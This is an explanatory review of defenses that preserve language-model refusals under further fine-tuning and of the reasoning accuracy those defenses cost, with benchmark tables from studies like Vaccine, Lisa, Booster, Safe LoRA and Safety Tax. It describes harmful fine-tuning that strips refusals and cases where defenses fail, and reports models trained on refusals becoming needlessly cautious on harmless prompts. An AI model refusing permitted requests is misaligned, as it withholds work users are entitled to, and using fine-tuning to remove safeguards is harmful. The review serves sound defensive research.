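# The reasoning-accuracy cost of applying chat-model fine-tuning defenses to reasoning models

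## What are fine-tuning defenses, and how can they cost a reasoning model accuracy?

Fine-tuning defenses are methods for preserving a language model's refusals when someone trains the model further. Before release, most developers teach a model to decline harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. Customers and researchers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to suit it to legal work or improve its mathematics, for example. This extra training often weakens the refusals. Most of the defenses were designed for and tested on chat models, which answer directly. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and safety training can lower their accuracy on problems in mathematics, code and science.

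### Chat models and reasoning models

Unlike a chat model, which starts on its answer at once, a reasoning model first writes a long thinking trace in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts over. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M produces a trace T and an answer A from a prompt x and a context C. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) are the best-known early reasoning models.

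Developers build reasoning models by training existing chat models further, and Wang and colleagues see no obvious structural difference between the two types. A defense written for a chat model will therefore usually run on a reasoning model without modification, but it may still harm the model's reasoning.

Developers use two main methods to train models to reason. The first is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a simple program compares each final answer with the known one (or runs the model's code against tests), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Because the reward depends mostly on the outcome, the model can develop its own way of reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1 largely this way. The second method is supervised training on long traces of worked reasoning, often collected from a stronger model.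 The new model learns to reproduce these traces token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Tax* that this method takes far less computing. It produced s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, two of the open models on which they tested safety training.

### Why further training removes refusals

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes a model's refusals, whether or not the trainer intends it. The usual setting is fine-tuning as a service, in which a customer uploads data and the company that owns the model trains on it and hosts the result. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the customer's data by the share p of harmful examples, which the customer may have planted or failed to notice. In its experiments, Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment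 of film reviews. A larger p made the model more harmful but barely changed its accuracy at this task, so a customer who tested only the task would miss the damage.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when none of the training data is harmful (p = 0). Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused to explain how to rob a bank, but it began to set out a plan after 200 training steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

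Fine-tuning on general instructions did most of the harm. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, every model except OLMo-2-13B kept its refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that GSM8K substantially reduced safety in two models, including the Llama model that kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the training recipe or the safety test probably explain some of the disagreement.

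Fine-tuning seems to impair refusal rather than the model's knowledge of what is harmful. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on each original model and then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions. Just before the answer began, the internal state for harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side, and the shift was larger where compliance had risen more. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model. If so, a defense has a fairly narrow mechanism to protect, and in principle it could do this without affecting the model's mathematical ability. But this evidence comes from chat models, and Cao and colleagues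 ran their dense Qwen3 models, which can also reason, with thinking switched off.

Reasoning training is a form of fine-tuning, and it can also severely damage a model's ability to refuse harmful requests, according to the review of earlier work in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). A developer may therefore need to restore that ability before any customer uses the model.

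### Three families of defense

Surveys sort defenses by when they are applied. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, groups them into pre-tuning, during-tuning and post-tuning defenses. The three families below include defenses from all three stages.

**Refusal data** are training examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can mix them into the customer's examples, so that the model keeps training on refusals while it learns the new task. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this defense. SafeInstr adds safety examples to the training set, while Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety examples and keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) close to where they were. Developers can also train on refusal data afterwards,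 in a separate round called safety realignment. DeepSeek followed roughly this order with R1, training reasoning first and harmlessness later. Fine-tuning services usually avoid realignment after a customer's job because, according to a survey by Huang and colleagues, it takes too much computing to repeat for every request and may undo part of what the customer wanted from the fine-tuning.

**Immunization** is safety training that a developer gives a model before release so that its refusals survive later fine-tuning. It suits developers who publish a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model where the developer can't monitor it. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) treat resistance as the main requirement. Resistance is strong if no amount of harmful training makes the model harmful, and weak if such training takes more steps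 than the attacker's budget allows. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that it learns to refuse despite the disturbance, while TAR trains the model to keep performing poorly on harmful examples even after an attack. The developer does this work only once, but the protection is then fixed, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a long fine-tuning run or a high learning rate may overcome it.

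**Safe-subspace projection** modifies the update, which is the change fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. The update can be treated as a vector with one component per weight. Projection keeps the part of this vector that lies along directions judged safe and discards the rest. This can be done at each training step or once at the end, as in Safe LoRA. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and in experiments by Cao and colleagues it weakened refusals more than LoRA did on the same models.

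### Two different costs

Refusals and mathematics depend on the same weights, so changing them to improve one can harm the other. Reasoning models may face a further risk because refusal data written for chat models contain short answers and little or no thinking, and a model trained on them may learn to think less about everything. Nguyen and colleagues observe that many defenses either protect too little or lower performance on the customer's task. Lower performance can mean two different kinds of loss, and a defense can cause either one without the other.

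One is accuracy that the model had and then lost. This is the safety tax proper:

$$\text{safety tax} = A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}$$

A is reasoning accuracy, the percentage of benchmark problems the model answers correctly, measured before and after safety training. If a reasoning model solves 80 of 100 problems before safety realignment and 71 after, the tax is 9 percentage points.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax the same way but counts any improvement as zero. This is harmless for a single result but misleading in an average. If accuracy falls by 3 points on one benchmark and rises by 3 on another, the average change is zero, but the average tax is 1.5 points. Chance fluctuations alone could therefore produce a small average tax.

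The other cost is accuracy that the model never gained, because the defense held back useful learning along with the harmful kind. Call it the forgone gain. With an asterisk for the defended model,

$$\text{forgone gain} = (A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{start}}) - (A^{*}_{\text{tuned}} - A^{*}_{\text{start}})$$

Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy and a customer fine-tunes it on worked mathematics. It reaches 62% without a defense but only 57% with safe-subspace projection, so the forgone gain is 5 points. Comparing the defended model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning would show no safety tax, because the model still improved. If the defense is instead immunization, which lowers the starting accuracy to 48%, and the same fine-tuning again ends at 57%, the final gap is still 5 points, but 2 of those points are safety tax and 3 are forgone gain.

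Safety realignment can impose only the tax, since no further learning follows it. Immunization can impose both. Mixing and projection act on a fine-tuning run, so the right comparison for them is the same run without the defense. This matters most when the customer's data are unrelated to reasoning. A model fine-tuned on customer-service dialogues may get worse at mathematics with or without a defense, and researchers who omit the undefended run will wrongly attribute that loss to the defense.

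The literature uses "stability" in two ways. For Rosati and colleagues, it means that immunization leaves performance on harmless tasks roughly unchanged, while "trainability" means that the immunized model can still learn a harmless task in a similar number of steps. They make trainability optional because a model that cannot learn anything new is still protected, but they expect people to remove defenses that block ordinary training. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, "stability" means equal performance on the customer's task with and without the defense, which is close to what Rosati and colleagues call trainability. Some recent work distinguishes performance on harmless tasks from trainability. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its method largely preserves both "benign utility and trainability".

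Sun and colleagues use the name safety tax for both costs. Besides the before-and-after definition, they define a tax for each step of a training run that combines safety and reasoning data, and they measure it against a step on the reasoning data alone. For a small learning rate η it comes to approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

where g_s and g_r are the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their inner product is negative, the tax is positive, and the safety part of the step undoes some of the reasoning part. The model may still be improving at mathematics during such a step, only more slowly than it would have, which makes this a forgone gain.

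### Benchmarks and percentage points

Most of the evidence on reasoning accuracy comes from a handful of public tests.

| Benchmark | Problems | Subject and form | One problem, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | US high-school mathematics competition; whole-number answers | 3.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry; four choices | 0.5 |
| MATH500 | 500 | Competition mathematics, from easy to hard | 0.2 |
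| GSM8K | 1,319 in the test set | School arithmetic word problems | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | Fourteen academic and professional subjects; up to ten choices | under 0.01 |
| HumanEval | 164 | Short Python functions, checked by running tests | 0.6 |
| MBPP | 974, of which 500 for testing | Basic Python programs, checked by running tests | 0.2 on the 500 |

A single result is less reliable when the benchmark is small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a fall of 10 points is three problems. For a model that solves about half the problems, the standard error due to the number of problems is roughly 9 points on AIME 2024 and between 3 and 4 on GPQA Diamond. Testing the same problems before and after, with several attempts at each, reduces the noise but does not remove it. Averages across benchmarks hide this noise, since an unweighted mean of AIME 2024 and MATH500 gives one AIME problem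 the weight of almost 17 MATH500 problems. Guessing also sets a floor on multiple-choice scores, which is about 25% on GPQA Diamond.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A fall from 60% to 45% is 15 points, but in relative terms the model has lost a quarter of its correct answers. The two measures can give very different impressions, because a 5-point loss is half the accuracy of a model that starts at 10% and about a twentieth of the accuracy of one that starts at 90%. Many papers, including *Safety Tax*, use a percent sign for percentage points.

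These studies usually measure safety by the harmful score, the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. A lower score is safer. A defense's loss of accuracy means little without this score, since a defense that has no effect on the model would lose no accuracy but wouldn't make it any safer.

### From "alignment tax" to "safety tax"

The idea of an "alignment tax" predates reasoning models. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested for such a tax, which they described as the concern that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". They used a mild intervention, placing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each task, and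 compared scores with and without them. On Python coding, the added text lowered small models' scores but raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On a word-prediction test, it caused a small loss at every size. They cautioned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance, and training on refusals is a much stronger intervention than a prompt.

Jan Leike's later essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led alignment work at OpenAI, separates the performance tax from the money and time that alignment takes. He notes that the performance tax is negative when alignment training improves benchmark scores. He also proposes measuring it by the extra compute a model needs when answering to recover its old score. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. That unit would suit reasoning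 models well, since they already use more compute to improve accuracy by writing longer traces, but benchmark points remain the standard measure.

By December 2024, GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* listed "safety tax" as a synonym. In March 2025, Huang and colleagues narrowed the phrase to its current meaning, the reasoning accuracy that a reasoning model loses when safety training restores its refusals.

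## How much accuracy did these defenses cost chat models?

On chat models, refusal-data mixing and the immunization method Booster caused almost no loss of accuracy on the customer's task. Lisa usually lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 2 to 5 percentage points, and the loss with Vaccine ranged from nothing to 18 points. Safe LoRA also seemed to do little harm, but its developers tested it mainly on dialogue summaries and general chat. These results date from 2023 to 2025 and mostly concern models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all now several generations old. The idea that such defenses barely reduce accuracy comes from these results.

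### What the papers measured

Most of the figures come from one test procedure. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) used an early version of it, and *Lisa* (2024) and *Booster* (2024) follow it closely. The researchers usually start from a pre-trained model without chat training, such as the base version of Llama-2-7B, and teach it to refuse by training it on harmful questions paired with safe answers. They then fine-tune it on a task, as a customer would, typically with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which 5% or 10% are harmful. Finally, they measure the model's harmful score and its accuracy on the customer's task.

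The papers measure the accuracy lost to a defense by comparing this accuracy with that of "plain fine-tuning", an undefended run with ordinary safety training followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The gap combines any safety tax with any forgone gain, and the two are hard to separate because the papers seldom report accuracy before the customer's fine-tuning.

Most of the tasks need little reasoning. In SST2, the model reads a sentence from a film review and answers "positive" or "negative". In AGNEWS, it identifies the topic of a news story. AlpacaEval consists of general requests, and another language model grades the answers. Only GSM8K regularly needs several steps of reasoning, and its worked solutions are a few lines long. The main experiments include no competition mathematics or code benchmarks.

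Even GSM8K mostly measured how well a model learned from the customer's data. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B immunized with the Vaccine defense solved 2.2% of the problems before the customer's fine-tuning and 20.2% afterwards. A model that starts so low has almost no mathematical ability to lose, so the test can only measure whether a defense slows learning.

### What the developers reported

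**Refusal-data mixing.** In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, plus 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions paired with safe responses from GPT-3.5, mostly refusals. Without these safety examples, 44 of the 50 hand-checked responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them made the model much less harmful.

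Accuracy hardly changed. With 2,000 safety examples, it went from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), from 34.8% to 34.6% on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and from 79.7% to 79.3% on PIQA (everyday physical common sense). Falcon-7B's accuracy was just as stable. But these benchmarks are a weak test of reasoning, because the software Bianchi and colleagues used scores them by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. The model writes nothing, so it cannot refuse or cut its working short.

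They did find that the safety data caused over-refusal. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" They did not test more than 2,000 examples, though they were certain that adding more would eventually damage the model's general performance.

**Immunization.** Vaccine lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 94.8% to 93.0% on SST2 and from 23.4% to 22.4% on GSM8K. It made no difference on AGNEWS and raised the AlpacaEval score by about a point. Huang and colleagues called the loss negligible. They tested on 500 GSM8K problems, so the one-point drop there amounts to five problems, well within chance. When they varied how they attached the LoRA matrices, Vaccine's effect on GSM8K ranged from a 3-point loss to a 3-point gain.

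Vaccine's protection was also modest. It reduced the harmful score from 52.8% to 42.8% after fine-tuning on SST2, but only from 68.4% to 65.0% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Going from the weakest to the strongest disturbance of the model's internal representations during safety training lowered the harmful score by about 10 points and SST2 accuracy by about 5.

Booster simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and teaches the model to learn as little as possible from it. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the harmful score after fine-tuning on SST2 from 33.7% to 8.3%, while accuracy stayed at about 93%. It raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.0 points on Llama-2-7B and 3.2 on Qwen2-7B, but lowered it by 1.1 on Gemma2-9B.

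*Booster* suggests that its defense can improve accuracy because ordinary safety training makes a model refuse even harmless questions, and Booster reduces this effect. The SST2 results fit this explanation. When the customer's data contained nothing harmful, plain fine-tuning reached 81.5% accuracy, against 92.9% with Booster. When 10% of the data were harmful, plain fine-tuning reached 93.1% and Booster's advantage disappeared, presumably because the harmful examples had trained the model out of refusing. If so, Booster's gains partly recover accuracy that the undefended model had lost through safety training.

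By default, **Lisa** alternates 100 training steps on refusal data with 900 on the customer's data, and it penalizes large weight changes during either phase. On SST2, it lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by about 0.1 points. On GSM8K, it lowered that model's accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9% and OPT-2.7B's from 6.6% to 2.4%, but raised Mistral-7B's from 24.3% to 28.0%.

The penalty probably caused the accuracy losses, because alternating without it gave 23.0% accuracy on Llama-2-7B and 7.4% on OPT-2.7B, slightly better than plain fine-tuning. But the penalty also provided most of the protection. On Llama-2-7B, the harmful score fell from 52.3% without a defense to 48.0% with alternation alone and 36.8% with the full method.

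**Safe-subspace projection.** *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Meta's chat models on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, then projected the weight update onto a safe subspace. It measured summary quality with Rouge-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 34% before fine-tuning, 50.7% after plain fine-tuning and 49.8% with Safe LoRA. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe LoRA lowered the score by 0.3 points. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5, and Safe LoRA lowered this rating from 2.63 to 1.30 for Llama-2 and from 1.65 to 1.27 for Llama-3.

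The accuracy loss was small partly because Hsu and colleagues projected only some of the layers, about 11% in Llama-2 and 35% in Llama-3. Projecting more layers tended to make the summaries worse.

They projected every layer only when all the training data were harmful. In that experiment they used MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 6.31 originally, 4.54 after the harmful fine-tuning and 6.34 after projection. The return to almost the original score suggests that full projection largely cancelled the update. That does no harm when the data contain nothing worth learning, but a customer who fine-tuned a model to improve its mathematics would lose most of the gain. MT-Bench includes some mathematics and coding questions, but its overall average could easily hide a loss in either.

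### Comparing the defenses on GSM8K

Developers choose the settings for their own method and for the methods they compare it with, so comparisons by other groups are a useful check. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran several of these defenses on three models in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*. They were also promoting their own method, Refusal-Teacher, but had no stake in how the older defenses ranked against each other. The customer's data were 1,000 examples, 90% from GSM8K and 10% harmful, so "task accuracy" here means accuracy on school mathematics.

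Llama3-8B reached 41.2% accuracy with plain fine-tuning, 23.2% with Vaccine, 38.9% with Lisa, 42.5% with refusal-data mixing and 44.0% with Booster. The table compares these results with the GSM8K figures from the earlier papers. The plain fine-tuning column gives accuracy in percent, and the columns to its right give the change in percentage points from adding each defense.

| Study | Model | Plain fine-tuning | Refusal-data mixing | Lisa | Vaccine | Booster |
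|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 23.4 | – | – | −1.0 | – |
| *Lisa* | OPT-2.7B | 6.6 | – | −4.2 | +0.1 | – |
| *Lisa* | Llama-2-7B | 22.1 | – | −4.2 | −3.0 | – |
| *Lisa* | Mistral-7B | 24.3 | – | +3.7 | −15.4 | – |
| *Booster* | Llama-2-7B | 16.1 | – | −4.3 | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| *Booster* | Gemma2-9B | 59.5 | – | −5.0 | −7.0 | −1.1 |
| *Booster* | Qwen2-7B | 66.8 | – | −5.2 | −3.2 | +3.2 |
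| Ham and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 41.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 | −18.0 | +2.8 |
| Ham and colleagues | Gemma2-9B | 56.8 | +1.9 | −2.4 | −4.1 | +0.5 |
| Ham and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 60.0 | +0.1 | −7.4 | +3.3 | +8.8 |

Differences of one or two points in accuracy mean little here. Plain fine-tuning of Qwen2-7B gave 66.8% in one study and 60.0% in another with nearly the same settings. Ham and colleagues report both 41.2% and 39.9% for plain fine-tuning of Llama3-8B in what they describe as the same setting.

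Vaccine lowered accuracy severely on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and its smallest reported loss on Llama-2-7B comes from the paper that introduced it. On Llama3-8B, accuracy was just as low when the customer's data were clean (22.9%, against 41.1% without a defense), so harmful data did not cause the loss. With 2,500 examples instead of 1,000, Vaccine reached 34.1% and plain fine-tuning 46.4%, which narrowed the gap from about 17 points to 12, as one would expect if immunization had made the model slower to learn. Most of this loss would count as forgone gain. A developer who had tested only short answers could easily have missed it, because on the same model Vaccine lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on SST2 and not at all on AGNEWS.

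Lisa lowered accuracy on the GSM8K math benchmark in eight of nine comparisons, and the losses were broadly similar across the three papers that tested it. The largest loss, 7.4 points on Qwen2-7B, is the least certain because repeated runs varied by about as much. Even on chat models, Lisa reduced accuracy more in mathematics than in sorting film reviews, where the loss was small.

Models trained with Booster lost little accuracy, but Booster did not always protect them. On Gemma2-9B, Ham and colleagues measured a harmful score of 29.0% with Booster and 26.1% without it. On Llama3-8B, Booster worked well when 10% of the customer's data were harmful, but at 30% the harmful score reached 65.1%, higher than the 57.3% from plain fine-tuning.

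Refusal-data mixing performed best of the four defenses. It did not lower accuracy on any of the three models, and it cut the harmful score from 19.5% to 6.6% on Llama3-8B, from 26.1% to 9.1% on Gemma2-9B and from 11.3% to 6.9% on Qwen2-7B. However, the customer's data were mathematics problems, so the models trained on mathematics throughout the run. The result doesn't show how mathematics accuracy would change if the customer's data were, say, legal documents.

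Safe LoRA was not part of this comparison, so its reputation for reducing performance only slightly is based on summarization and chat scores, with no separate score for mathematics.

### The cost of ordinary safety training

All these comparisons use a model with ordinary safety training as the baseline. Two of the papers also fine-tuned models without safety training, and those models did better on GSM8K. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B reached 27.8% without safety training, 23.4% with it and 22.4% with Vaccine. Ordinary safety training therefore lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, and Vaccine lowered it by one more.

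*Lisa* gives a more striking example, in which Mistral-7B reached 34.6% without safety training and 24.3% with it, a loss of 10.3 points. Lisa's apparent gain of 3.7 points on this model recovered only about a third of that loss. Safety training lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on Llama-2-7B and by 0.6 on OPT-2.7B, which could solve few of the problems to begin with. On SST2, Mistral-7B lost only 0.2 points.

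Ham and colleagues found that Llama3-8B was more accurate when it was trained on mathematics and safety together than when safety training came first. When they gave the model safety training and then fine-tuned it on clean GSM8K data, its accuracy was 41% to 43%, depending on the amount of safety data. When they trained the original model on mathematics and 1,000 safety examples together, its accuracy was 47.6% and its harmful score was lower. They conclude that safety training leaves the weights at a poor starting point for learning a new task.

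They also found that about 35% of the safety and mathematics gradients pointed in opposing directions in the combined run, compared with about 4% in the runs that put safety first. Each conflicting step undoes some of the progress in mathematics, according to Sun and colleagues' formula, yet the combined run ended with the higher accuracy. The frequency of conflict during training therefore does not reliably predict the final drop in accuracy, at least when the runs start from different weights.

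In a later study, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave finished chat models safety training without training them on a customer's task afterwards. They collected about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, had OpenAI's o1-mini answer them, and used LoRA to train three smaller models to imitate the answers. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, can also write thinking traces, but the training examples contained only answers.

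GSM8K accuracy fell in every case:

| Model | Before | After all of o1-mini's answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

These losses are too large to be due to chance on a test of 1,319 problems. They are also a safety tax in the strict sense, because accuracy fell rather than just failing to improve. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 4.6 points, which increased its number of wrong answers by more than half.

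At first, the training made the models less safe. The share of harmful prompts that produced unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% on Gemma-2-2B-IT, and by smaller amounts on the other two. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the cause was o1-mini's more nuanced answers, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. When they kept only the simple refusals, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B became safer than they were before training, while Gemma-2-2B-IT was still less safe. The loss in mathematics remained even after this change.

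They attribute the lost accuracy to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier abilities. A simpler cause of some of the loss may be their test prompt for Llama and Qwen, which included instructions to work step by step but also to "provide only the final numerical answer". After training on thousands of refusals, a model may follow the second instruction more closely and skip the working.

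The difference between Zhang and colleagues' results and those of Bianchi and colleagues probably has a lot to do with the share of refusals in the training data. Bianchi and colleagues mixed safety examples into general instructions, at no more than one-eleventh of the total, while Zhang and colleagues trained on safety data alone. The two studies also used different benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the mix, but the GSM8K results for refusal-data mixing are consistent with this explanation. Chat models lost little accuracy when refusal data were a small part of a larger training run, but a separate round of safety training lowered their scores in school mathematics by 4 to 9 points.

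## What happens when a reasoning model is trained on refusals?

Training a reasoning model only on refusals can cut its accuracy by about half. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 refusals that contained almost no thinking, and its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. When they instead used 1,000 refusals with long thinking traces, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the resulting model still gave harmful answers to about three in ten harmful requests.

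The larger loss is several times the 4 to 9 points that chat models lost in school mathematics after a separate round of safety training. The study did not test whether the same training lowers accuracy more in reasoning models than in chat models.

### How the experiment worked

SafeChain is a safety dataset with long thinking traces. Its developers claimed that training on it makes reasoning models safer without making them worse at reasoning, and Huang and colleagues wanted to check this. They described producing a reasoning model as a two-stage pipeline of reasoning training followed by safety realignment.

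*Safety Tax* used a simplified version of the pipeline DeepSeek described for R1. It skipped the first stage by downloading finished reasoning models. For the second stage, it used supervised training instead of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and it cautions that its findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also intended its second stage to keep improving the model's reasoning, whereas the realignment data in *Safety Tax* consisted only of harmful questions and refusals. A developer who followed DeepSeek more closely might therefore lose less accuracy.

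The main model, s1.1-32B, is a version of Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with further supervised training on about 1,000 worked reasoning traces. The researchers realigned it separately on two datasets.

The researchers built **DirectRefusal** themselves by taking harmful questions and refusals from an existing collection, BeaverTails-refusal, and putting the same thinking trace before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" In one example, the user asks the model to say something bad, and the model writes only that sentence as its trace before politely declining. TianshengHuang's page for *DirectRefusal* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists 1,000 training examples with labels for fourteen kinds of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism.

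**SafeChain** has about 40,000 examples, from which the researchers sampled 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests. Its traces are long and vary by request. For example, when a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, the trace covers why someone might want them, the relevant law, the damage a leak could do, and how to reply courteously. The answer that follows is a refusal.

Training on each dataset used full fine-tuning for five epochs (passes through the data), with a learning rate that started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and then decayed. On eight Nvidia H200 processors, training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, whose longer traces need more computation.

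Huang and colleagues measured the harmful score by asking each model 1,000 unseen questions from BeaverTails and having a classifier judge the answers. This test probably favors DirectRefusal over SafeChain, because DirectRefusal's questions come from the same family of data. The score also counts mild offenses. In one example, a user asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and the classifier flags the original model's answer as offensive language.

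In the same example, the model trained on DirectRefusal wrote the fixed sentence and declined. The model trained on SafeChain still thought at length and did not refuse, but it wrongly concluded that Spanish has no such word beginning with "f", though the original model had found one. The researchers suggest that weaker reasoning may have caused the mistake, but a single answer is very limited evidence.

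### What s1.1-32B lost

All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Original chat model | s1.1-32B | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.67 | 40.00 | 13.33 | 30.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | 40.40 | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 |
| MATH500 | 65.20 | 91.60 | 48.80 | 87.40 |
| Average accuracy | 40.76 | 63.40 | 32.49 | 56.31 |
| Harmful score | 16.70 | 60.40 | 0.80 | 30.80 |

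Reasoning training had raised average accuracy by 22.64 points and the harmful score by 43.70. DirectRefusal then eliminated almost all harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.91 points, more than reasoning training had added. The resulting model scored below the chat model it was built from on every benchmark. The difference was one problem on AIME but 82 of 500 on MATH500.

The MATH500 result is the most surprising. Accuracy fell to 49% after DirectRefusal, even though the chat model solved 65% of those problems without a long thinking trace. If DirectRefusal had only switched off the long traces, accuracy should have been about 65%. The model may have stopped showing even brief working, or it may have refused some of the problems. Huang and colleagues do not report the length of its traces on the benchmarks or how often it refused, so we can't tell from the scores whether the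 model lost the ability to solve these problems or failed to use it.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained on DirectRefusal refused harmless requests substantially more often than untrained models or models trained on SafeChain. It attributes the other two groups' low refusal rates to a tendency to try to solve whatever the user asks, harmful or not, which would also explain why models trained on SafeChain still gave so many harmful answers.

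SafeChain's accuracy loss was much smaller, at 7.09 points on average, and less certain, because three AIME problems account for almost half of it. Still, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, by 3 problems on AIME, 14 on GPQA Diamond and 21 on MATH500.

### Why the short refusals did more damage

DirectRefusal's fixed trace is a plausible cause of the difference. Over five epochs, s1.1-32B trained on the same opening sentence 5,000 times, and never on a harmless question that needed a different opening. The easiest way to fit such data is to make that sentence, or at least a very short trace, more likely after any question. SafeChain's sample trace opens with "Okay, so I just received this message", much as s1.1-32B opens its own traces, so training on SafeChain should change the model's openings less.

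However, the study does not test this explanation. The two datasets also differ in their questions, the wording of their refusals and the model that wrote the text, and any of these could matter. There is also some evidence that short traces are not harmful in themselves. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which safety data with shorter traces gave a better balance of safety and reasoning. Short traces may be much less damaging when they vary with the question than when one sentence is repeated a thousand times.

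Training on 1,000 refusals may also have undone the model's reasoning so easily because the model had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. But LIMO-32B, which learned to reason from 817 examples, lost about as much accuracy on GPQA Diamond after DirectRefusal as a DeepSeek model with far more reasoning training.

### The price of each point of safety

Because DirectRefusal also made the model much safer than SafeChain did, comparing only the accuracy losses is unfair to it. One way to allow for this is to divide the accuracy lost by the reduction in the harmful score. For DirectRefusal this gives

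$$\frac{63.40 - 32.49}{60.40 - 0.80} = \frac{30.91}{59.60} \approx 0.52$$

and for SafeChain

$$\frac{63.40 - 56.31}{60.40 - 30.80} = \frac{7.09}{29.60} \approx 0.24$$

Accuracy therefore fell by about half a point for each point of reduction in harmful score with DirectRefusal, and by a quarter of a point with SafeChain. Most of SafeChain's advantage comes from MATH500, where the ratio is 0.72 for DirectRefusal and 0.14 for SafeChain. On AIME the ratios are much closer, at 0.45 and 0.34.

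The ratio is only a rough guide, since each point of safety may not reduce accuracy by the same amount. SafeChain's harmful score of 30.8% is still nearly twice the original chat model's 16.7%, so this amount of SafeChain data is not enough to get back to the chat model's level. The study doesn't show how much more accuracy would be lost in closing the remaining 14-point gap.

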